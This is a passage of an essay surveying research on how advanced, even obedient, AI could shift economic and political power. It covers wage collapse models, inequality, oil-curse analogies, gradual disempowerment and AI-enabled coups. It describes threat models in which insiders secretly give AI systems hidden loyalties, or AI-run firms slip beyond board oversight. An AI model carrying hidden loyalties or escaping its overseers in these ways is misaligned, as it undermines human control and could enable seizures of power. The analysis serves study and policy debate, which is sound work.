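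*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the two main contenders, the United States and China, might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why a lead in AI might or might not last. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI, and China had 15%, but China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. Countries with less computing power hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal thinks they may never catch up if the best AI keeps requiring huge amounts of money and energy and can also improve itself, though he doesn't assume that superintelligence will arrive.

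Segal also points out that private companies control much of the American lead. In 2024 they invested more than $109 billion in AI in the United States, while the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These companies could cut weaker countries off from their models in a dispute over tax or regulation. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in an argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A government can't assume its companies' AI makes it more powerful, even if the AI does exactly what the companies want.

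Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion worth of self-replicating machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would also need a near-monopoly on the best AI and a government that let this happen.

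### Whether one benign winner would be better

Rivalry would pressure countries to spend their new wealth on more machines, because a country that spends more on houses and hospitals grows more slowly. In an example from Part 1 of Binder's study, a country that reinvests half its output is producing, after two years, only about half as much as a rival that started equal and reinvested everything. If both reinvested everything, neither would gain on the other, and their citizens would get little of the new wealth while the race continued.

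A dominant power could stop this. It could afford to spend more on people because no rival would be close behind, and it could enforce limits on waste heat and dangerous weapons. It might also prevent a nuclear war between great powers. If its government respected other countries and shared the gains, most people might be better off than under several frightened rivals with equally obedient AI.

Some historical evidence supports this argument. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had by far the largest economy. It didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union, and it helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan, which became its economic competitors. But in the 1950s it helped overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala. The United States also had few bombs at first and needed allies, whereas a country with 95% of world output and AI that could do any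 job would have much less reason to care what its allies thought.

Its good intentions would also have to last. If a government that respects other countries had a 5% chance each decade of being replaced by one that doesn't, the chance of this happening at least once in 200 years would be 64%. The AI would obey the new government just as it had obeyed the old one, and no other country would be strong enough to resist. Even a well-meaning government could be wrong about what people elsewhere need, and those people would have no way to make it change its policies. Unlike a world authority set up by agreement, it might never have promised them a say in its decisions.

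The case for a benign winner is therefore stronger if its dominance is temporary. The winning country could use its lead to get rivals to accept weapons limits and inspections of one another's AI projects, then let its technology spread while they were still too weak to break the agreement. But the country would have to give up its lead while it could still keep it, and the others couldn't force it to.

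## An economy in which human work cannot pay for human needs

However fast a country's economy grows, its people need a way to get a share of what it produces, and most now get theirs by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. Aligned AI could break this link without anyone intending harm. If a machine can do a job more cheaply than a person, each employer gains by using the machine, and an employer who refuses may lose customers to competitors who use it.

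### What a worker can earn when AI can do the job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in an economy where computers could do every useful job, given enough computing power. A worker's wage could not exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If a firm can translate a contract using $40 worth of computing, it will pay a human translator at most $40, however much the customer values the translation or the translator needs the money. The translator still earns something, because hiring a person frees the computers for other work.

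People might keep some jobs. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and live performance. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Firms may leave supplementary work to people, but only where people do it for less than the computing would cost, so that cost limits wages there too.

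Wages therefore level off while the economy keeps growing. If the world had 1,000 times as much computing power as all its workers' brains put together, wages would make up at most about 0.1% of income.

Restrepo still expects workers as a group to earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always go back to working without it. Suppose 1,000 people can produce $50 million worth of goods a year without AGI. If employers in the AI economy offered them only $30,000 each, they could leave, trade with one another and make $50,000 each. Some workers could still lose a lot, because their pay would drop at once if a new algorithm let computers do the last task that only their kind of worker could do.

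This guarantee covers only what people can produce by themselves, because labour is the only input in Restrepo's economy before AGI. Today's wages also depend on factories and equipment that most workers don't own. The people who leave would need land too, and AI companies might outbid them for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if such resources are scarce.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

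*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes that the economy needs many small tasks and that machines become able to do them in order of difficulty. When machines take over a task, output rises, but workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment pushes wages back up, because additional machines make the work that only people can do more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

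Wages can fall sharply even while some tasks still need people. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and each machine does as much as a worker at any task it has mastered. Once machines can do ten of every 11 tasks, the ten machines cover those ten and the worker covers the last one. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

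They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise for ever, as output grows by about 2% a year |
| **Baseline AGI** | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| **Aggressive AGI** | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
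| **Bout of automation** | A large share of tasks very quickly, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the two AGI scenarios in Korinek and Suh's model, output ends up growing by 18% a year, but the model's figures imply that wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level. This is consistent with Restrepo, because the lower wage is exactly what a worker in Korinek and Suh's model could produce without any machines, and that is the minimum in both papers. The papers differ in how far wages can fall before they reach it.

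Society could also keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth so much, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew them perfectly could give them the attention of a whole team of experts at any hour. Some people probably would, but they would need an income to pay for one.

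### What the job market shows so far

In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI seems to speed up some tasks much more than the work as a whole. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%.

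Neither result is strong evidence about full automation. The gap for young workers could come from firms hiring fewer beginners while still needing experienced staff, and 30% more releases could mean that people are still a bottleneck. Healthy wages wouldn't be strong evidence either, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario wages rise before they collapse. Data from the first few years might look much the same in that scenario as under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, concludes that governments need policies they can adapt as events unfold.

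### Machines that need the same land

Even the business-as-usual scenario can end badly for workers if machines need something that is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh rerun the scenario with a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines. As the fixed input runs short, new machines become less profitable, so investment slows and automation outpaces it.

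Korinek had already explored a harsher version with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and artificially intelligent agents as two populations in a Malthusian race. Both can work, and both need resources to survive and multiply. AI agents become better at producing goods and take fewer and fewer resources to make, while people need about as much food and space as ever.

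Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first, because AI makes many goods cheaper and mostly uses materials that people have little use for, such as silicon. Later, AI agents multiply and bid up the price of land and energy, so people who live on wages can afford less of both. The population could shrink without anyone starving, because many couples might decide they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

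Korinek and Stiglitz describe AI agents that people don't own or control. If every AI has an owner, people and companies bid for land for their machines, and the profits go to human beings. But someone who owns neither land nor machines still faces the same prices.

Rough current figures show how this competition might go. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and 8.3 billion people, or nearly 2,000 square metres per person. The food a person eats provides about 120 watts. A solar farm on the same plot could supply about 20 kilowatts on average, more than 150 times as much and enough to run ten leading AI chips, including their servers and cooling.

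Each chip can do about 2.5 quadrillion calculations a second, so the plot could support about 25 quadrillion. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10 quadrillion to 1,000 quadrillion. The land that feeds one person could therefore power computing equivalent to between a fortieth of a brain and two and a half brains. If chips became 100 times more efficient, the range would be 2.5 to 250 brains.

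The landowner would compare prices. A wheat crop from the plot might sell for about $150 a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for nearly $9,000. Today, most of that would pay for the panels, but robots could make panels much more cheaply, leaving more to spend on land.

Data centres don't need farmland yet. Solar farms work well in deserts, and even with gaps between the panels, farms on a tenth of the world's land would supply about seven times as much energy as people use now. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and think this share may stay low for a long time. But an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need seven times as much energy in less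 than three years. Governments could still reserve cropland for food, since it covers only about a ninth of the world's land. They might not, though, and people without an income would then be unable to outbid the machines for it.

### What happened to working horses

Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and farmers used around a quarter of the country's cropland to feed them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work, there were about 3 million. A horse could pull a plough as well as ever, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. A person could be in the same position if a day's work earned $5 and a day's food and shelter cost $10.

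Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines and so get a share of what the machines produce. They can also elect governments that could tax machines, and they can decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas horses' owners decided how many foals to breed.

These differences don't protect everyone. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. And a vote helps only if the voter's government can tax the machines. If nearly all the robots and data centres were in the United States and China, a garment worker in Bangladesh could vote in every election and still get nothing from those machines.

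### Living on capital

People who owned enough shares could live on the profits. If machines earned 18% a year, $100,000 in shares would bring in $18,000 a year without reducing the original sum. But ownership is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give figures of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could eventually raise the income Gini to about 0.95.

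Many families' savings are in assets that are unlikely to gain much from an automated economy. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, usually their own home. Robot makers and the very rich will have little reason to buy a cheap house in Kansas City. The fastest-growing companies may also stay closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

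Trammell and Patel build on the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and get better returns. They think he was wrong about the past because when rich people built more factories, they had to compete for workers, which raised wages and reduced profits. If robots can do all the work, building more factories would no longer have this effect.

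Suppose two families start with the same fortune and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of what it earns, so its fortune grows by 18% a year. The other reinvests half, so its fortune grows by 10%. After 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by combining imported equipment with their own cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

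*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. Labour's share of income can fall to zero only if people have no advantage left in any task or capital keeps growing without limit. Savers usually want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year, after the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If adding machines pushes returns below that, people stop adding them, and capital's share might stop rising at 60% or 70%. Rapid progress also makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, so investors need to earn more from it while it lasts.

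That is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but a stable share doesn't guarantee a wage that pays for food and somewhere to live. In Korinek and Suh's example with scarce minerals, investment eventually stops and workers keep a small share of income for ever, yet their wages still fall.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

Governments could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. World output is about $120 trillion a year, which gives the following costs for a payment to all 8.3 billion people:

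| Payment per person | Cost per year | Share of world output today | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$3 a day** | $9 trillion | 8% | 0.8% |
| **$10 a day** | $30 trillion | 25% | 2.5% |
| **$12,000 a year** | $100 trillion | 83% | 8% |

The first payment is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. The last payment would be impossible today but fairly cheap after an industrial explosion if prices stayed the same. If machines drove up the cost of land and energy, $12,000 might buy much less. Korinek and Stiglitz propose, among other measures, regularly adjusting people's income to keep up with these prices.

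Taxing natural resources would be the simplest way to raise the money, since nobody can move a copper mine to a tax haven. But if these resources earn 5% of world income, taking all of it would raise only about $6 trillion a year, or $2 a day per person. Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steep tax on capital in general, and especially on large inheritances, with higher rates for richer people.

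Owners can avoid a tax on capital by building their next factories somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If the capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the profits from both countries into the low-tax one, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the other country after about eight years. If the capital earns 100% a year, this will take less than a year. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its taxes low even if all of them would like to raise more money. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would have to be global, and a tax haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

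Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers during the transition. As long as production requires both people and machines, a tax that leads to fewer machines also lowers wages. This would matter much less once machines could work without people. A tax might therefore do the most harm while most people still have jobs, but if governments wait until wages collapse, the owners of the machines might be powerful enough to block it.

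### Whether owners would keep their property

Shares and pensions are useful only as long as governments and courts protect them. Retired people keep their homes and savings without working, but the laws that protect them also protect younger workers, who hope to retire one day. It's less clear whether people would keep their property if nobody's work mattered. Governments have taken property from people who seemed to contribute nothing, as Russia's did from landowners after 1917.

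Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. They describe two possible outcomes if AI replaces that work. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, and perhaps get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford basic needs because AI has outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies that gain from automation could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to protect everyone else.

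Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy and redistribution can survive. Taxes on the rich would no longer discourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than high wages. A separate problem is that governments might stop listening to voters whose work they didn't need.

People might also sell their property voluntarily. A family short of money might accept a good price for its farm, spend the money within a few years and have nothing left when land prices rose further. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest it might be necessary to stop people from selling certain land and energy rights to AI agents. This would protect the family from a bad decision, but it would also stop them from selling for a good reason.

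### Firms that trade mainly with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how an economy might stop serving people even though they still own it. In his story, companies hand their management to AI because automated firms negotiate and produce faster. The firms that supply materials, buildings, electricity and machinery increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. Board members can't follow what their companies are doing, but a company that slowed down to explain would lose business. The web keeps expanding until it has used up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

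Christiano doubted that this could happen if the AI managers were aligned with their owners. An aligned manager would automate the firm and make the same trades, but it would use the profits as the shareholders wanted. If food was running short, it would work as hard to get food for them as other firms did to get electricity. It could also warn the board that all the firms were heading for disaster, and the boards could look for an agreement. Competition may force firms to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. Christiano thought the cost of looking after people would be tiny compared with everything the firms produced. He saw more danger in war and insecure property rights.

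Critch replied that he was describing a failure to bargain, in which each board tells its AI to move faster because the other boards are doing the same, even though all would prefer to slow down. He agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that firms which ignored human values could gain a decisive advantage early on. He also considered alignment a matter of degree, so small errors could add up over very many decisions.

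Christiano's objection is convincing for the owners, if their AI does what they want and they can still enforce their rights. It is much less convincing for everyone else. Suppose ten million people own all the firms. Their AI managers could keep those ten million well fed, then sell the rest of the world's farmland to the highest-bidding data-centre company.

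## States that no longer depend on their citizens

A government could forbid that sale, or tax the owners and feed everyone else, and voters can press it to do so. Governments have also had their own reasons to look after people, because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If aligned AI replaced people in all these roles, people would have only their votes to protect them.

### Competition and the treatment of citizens

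MacInnes and Dafoe argue that a harmless-looking technology can make people worse off by helping harmful institutions compete. "Anarchy as Architect", their 2024 article with Ben Garfinkel in International Studies Quarterly, applies this argument to states. A state with stronger institutions can conquer its neighbours or frighten them into copying it. Kulveit and colleagues quote the article's claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

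Farming probably spread through competition, even though early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than foragers. Farmland could feed many more people per square kilometre. Grain also ripens at a predictable time and keeps well, so rulers could tax it and use it to feed soldiers. Foragers who preferred their old way of life could rarely defend it against neighbours who outnumbered them.

Military technology has sometimes favoured ordinary people. Athens had around 200 warships when it fought Persia in 480 BC, and each needed about 170 rowers. Many of the rowers were citizens too poor to buy armour, and over the next few decades poor citizens gained much more say in governing the city. An Athenian writer who disliked democracy admitted that this was fair, since poor men rowed the ships that made the city powerful.

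In more recent centuries, military defeat or the fear of it often led rulers to make reforms. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army, and Russia did the same in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. Japan's government introduced compulsory schooling and conscription in the 1870s, partly because it feared Western powers. Poland's nobles long refused to pay for a large army, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

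The same pressure could make a government crueller. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced ones and had to catch up in ten. His government took grain from peasants to pay for factories, and more than five million people died in the famine that followed. Germany invaded ten years after the speech, and the Soviet Union won partly with weapons from those factories. Competition may not have required the famine, since historians still dispute whether the country could have industrialised as fast without such brutality.

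Beyond individual examples, there is systematic evidence that competition changes what governments do. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. Those technologies could be railways and vaccines or better artillery, so the finding doesn't show whether ordinary people gain.

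Competition between states can protect their citizens. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* presents a model in which rulers have to provide good public services when workers and investors can easily move abroad. Citizens then have less need to fight for democracy, and rulers have less reason to resist it. Post-war data support one prediction of the model, that a country's level of democracy changes less often when its neighbours are open to foreign capital. But automation could weaken this protection, because a ruler who needs data centres instead of workers only has to please the data centres' owners.

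Automation could reverse the advantage a state gets from treating its people well. Suppose two states have equal populations. One educates its people and lets them choose their work, which costs more but makes them more productive. The other forces people to work and spends as little on them as it can. Each state can spend whatever is left over on weapons and new factories.

| Units per person | Free state | Coercive state |
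|---|---|---|
| **Output when people do the work** | 10 | 6 |
| **Spending on people** | 4 | 2 |
| **Left over** | 6 | 4 |
| **Output when machines do the work** | 20 | 20 |
| **Spending on people** | 4 | 2 |
| **Left over** | 16 | 18 |

Before automation, the free state has 50% more than its rival to spend on competition. After automation, the coercive state has about 12% more. But if machines raised output to 200, the free state would have 196 left over and the coercive state 198, a difference of 1%. A very rich state could therefore treat its people well without falling far behind. Competition would do the most damage early on, while looking after people was still expensive. Later, a government might neglect people mainly because it no longer gained anything by helping them.

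### Soldiers and the vote

Governments' need for large armies has varied with technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that armies grew in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply far more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made huge armies less useful.

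During the era of mass armies, soldiers sometimes got political rights in return for fighting. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and Sweden extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, which increased the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Britain also let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. Mass armies also helped make taxes more progressive. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and Scheve and Stasavage argue that conscription strengthened the case for taxing the rich, since other people were risking their lives.

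*Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, tests several explanations for why European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938. Unrest within a country could be a cause or a result of its voting laws, so Aidt and Jensen use revolutions in neighbouring countries to estimate the threat of revolution its rulers faced. They find strong evidence that this threat led to wider voting rights, and some evidence that war did. They find little support for the theory that countries extend the vote because they become richer and better educated.

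Conscription alone isn't enough to give citizens political power. Prussia had it from 1814, but until 1918 its voting system gave the rich far more influence than the poor. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history but no free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South couldn't vote until the 1960s.

People kept their rights after governments stopped needing conscripts. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1949 and the United States ended the draft in 1973, and both continued to hold elections. But both governments still depended on their people's labor and taxes, and the American army still needed volunteers. No government has yet been able to do without labor, taxes and military service from its people all at once, so there is no example of what happens to people's rights when one can.

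### Oil money and taxpayers

Oil-rich governments have the least need to tax their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people have less reason to demand a say in how they are governed. It can also pay for a larger security force.

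Countries with oil may differ from others in many ways, so the economist Kevin Tsui studied what happened after countries discovered it. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), he estimated that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. Few countries will ever find that much oil, which is roughly what Iraq started with.

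*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies had, in some cases from 1800, and found that relying more on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil has harmed democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil that foreign companies had been selling. If so, private ownership of AI might be safer for democracy than state ownership, because the government wouldn't get the money directly. But a government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would still have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters.

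Norway is the best-known exception to the oil curse. All adults could vote by 1913, more than half a century before the first big oil discovery in its waters. The government's oil fund is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. Botswana has also held regular elections while getting much of its revenue from diamonds, and its ruling party accepted defeat in 2024. Democratic institutions can evidently survive a windfall if they predate it. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway is weaker evidence about a country where nobody needs to work or pay taxes.

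People without political influence can still be well off. Qatar's rulers provide citizens with free healthcare and don't tax their wages, but don't let them choose their government. But in Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, much of the population has stayed poor despite the country's oil. Citizens of both countries depend on their rulers' willingness to share the wealth.

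Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Some oil-rich governments have neglected education, and Drago and Laine expect that once AI can do ordinary people's work, powerful people and institutions will similarly invest less in them. AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because even an oil-rich dictator needs police, officials and engineers, and AI could replace them too. Drago and Laine want to spread AI that makes individuals more productive, strengthen democratic institutions, and protect against AI catastrophes without concentrating control. But giving everyone AI would preserve their bargaining power only as long as a person using AI could do valuable work that AI couldn't do alone.

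Poorer democracies could be in trouble sooner. Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, warns that AI could bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The countries that lost it might also lose some of the development and equality that help keep democracies stable. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) warns more generally that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

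### Losing influence in several places at once

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the state and other institutions, could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions and none tried to seize power. People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also without meaning to, because the institutions need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

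Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so firms mostly produce what people will buy. Employees also influence firms by striking or avoiding industries they consider harmful. People would lose much of this influence if their wages collapsed. The loss could begin before AI was better than people at their jobs. Students who expect AI to take over translation may not train as translators, which would leave firms with fewer good translators and more reason to use AI.

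Ideas and customs also compete. A belief that leads its followers to starve usually dies out with them, which limits how much harm a successful belief can do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a belief could keep spreading even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and Microsoft hadn't wanted it. But a character that people found charming might spread faster, and companies would have less reason to remove it.

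Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments could use AI to replace officials and judges as well as soldiers. Today an official can bend a harsh rule, and a judge can interpret an unclear law in someone's favour. AI might apply rules more consistently and with less corruption, and many people would welcome the lower crime and better services. But AI could also write laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them, and politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass. Governments would be under pressure to accept this if slower human officials put their country at a disadvantage.

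Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but influence can also flow the other way. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and the public. Even a successful remedy can move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone a generous income, nobody would go hungry, but the government could threaten to cut off protesters' payments. The protesters would have no taxes to withhold in response. Giving voters more power would help, unless AI-made propaganda had already changed what they wanted.

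Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong or fast any of these effects would be, but they suggest ways to measure them, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex laws have become and how much popular culture people still create. They often describe power as passing to AI. But if every system obeys its owner, power passes instead to the owners and officials who give the orders, and a few people could gain a great deal of influence while everyone else lost it.

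"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. According to the paper, limits on AI would probably work mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

### Coups with obedient machines

A small group could also take power suddenly. Coups usually need many soldiers to cooperate, and some refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other units went and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

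Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. Real coups have better odds, because officers don't decide independently. Each tries to guess what the others will do. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Uncertainty about who will obey still discourages plotters, but someone who controlled a sufficiently powerful and obedient AI army wouldn't need any of the commanders, which would remove much of that uncertainty.

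*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI that was loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her, and an army might then buy them without knowing about that loyalty. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or design new weapons.

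Davidson and colleagues recommend making AI that refuses to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several groups access to the best systems. A military AI that refuses to help with coups would sometimes have to disobey the president. Someone would also have to decide in advance how it should behave in a disputed election, when each side might accuse the other of attempting a coup.

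AI can also help a government stop a revolt before soldiers have to choose a side. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research on China by the economist Martin Beraja and others. Where there was more unrest, police departments and other local agencies later bought more facial-recognition AI, which helped the government limit protest. The purchases also encouraged companies to develop better software. This research suggests that dictatorships may innovate quite well in technologies that help them stay in power, although many people have hoped that they will fall behind because they stifle innovation.

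### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

While people still had votes, shares and public offices, aligned AI could warn them that they were losing influence. They could ask it which reforms would leave them powerless and what to do instead. Greenblatt raised a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, doubting that gradual disempowerment was plausible if people could align individual AI systems cheaply.

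*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes an earlier version of the objection, apparently from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. Because the scenario involves no major deception by AI, people could use AI to predict the outcome and ask how to avoid it. This was Barnett's biggest reason for not putting the scenario's probability above 50%, though he thought people might still fail to take the necessary steps. Kulveit says Barnett later seemed to view such a future as inevitable and good, and wanted it to come sooner. If so, warnings may not be enough, because people can accept the same prediction and disagree about whether to prevent it.

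Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could notice what was happening and still be unable to coordinate to stop it. A company director might believe an AI's warning that automation would weaken democracy, but automate anyway to avoid losing customers. The company could then use its profits to lobby against restrictions. An aligned AI adviser also serves whoever owns it. If a president would personally benefit from weaker courts, his AI could help him weaken them.

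Voters could solve the directors' problem within their own country with a law that applied to every company, but they couldn't pass laws for rival countries. The objection is therefore most convincing for a rich, well-defended democracy that acts early, and least convincing for a small one that fears its neighbours.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that liberal institutions could adapt again. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. Property rights and freedom of contract made industrial growth possible. Democratic governments built welfare states for people who would otherwise have missed out on its gains, through reforms whose details nobody could have predicted.

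This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume institutions will stay the same. But Aidt and Jensen's results suggest that rulers extended the vote at least partly because they feared revolution. If later reforms also depended on workers' power to cause trouble, liberalism's success since Marx is weaker evidence about a world where workers have lost that power.

### Why lost influence would be hard to regain

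In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent movements tend to attract more people and are better at winning over soldiers and officials. These movements' strength comes largely from refusing to cooperate, which works only if the government needs their cooperation.

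Suppose workers contribute 60% of a country's output. If a tenth of them strike, output directly falls by about 6%, and by more if other firms depend on their work. If workers contribute only 1%, a strike by every worker in the country reduces output by 1%. The government could wait much longer than the strikers could go without pay.

Armed rebels would have similar trouble. Soldiers who change sides bring weapons, training and information, but obedient machines wouldn't change sides unless someone hacked them or their owners defected. AI surveillance might also identify the rebels' leaders before they had many followers.

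Rulers might still quarrel, and one of them could promise people new rights in return for support. Members of ruling elites have done this before, but they usually wanted votes, taxes or soldiers from the people they helped. A faction with enough machines would have little use for any of these. People might have to hope that some rulers wanted to share power because it was right.

Even a sympathetic government couldn't quickly replace machines with people after a generation in which few had trained as engineers, officials or soldiers. If it did so gradually, its economy and army might become weaker than those of rivals that kept using machines. Each government could therefore have a reason to leave its people powerless, even if all governments would prefer every country to depend on its citizens again.

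People have more bargaining power now, while a general strike can still stop trains and close factories. They could use it to demand constitutional protections that would be hard to repeal later. But most of them would have to act while they still had jobs and votes, before they felt the loss they were trying to prevent.

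## Mass-destruction weapons within reach of small groups

A government that no longer needed its citizens might still have reason to fear them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because the materials are hard to make. If a new technology made an equally deadly weapon cheap and easy to build, everyone would have to worry about what a few angry people might do with it.

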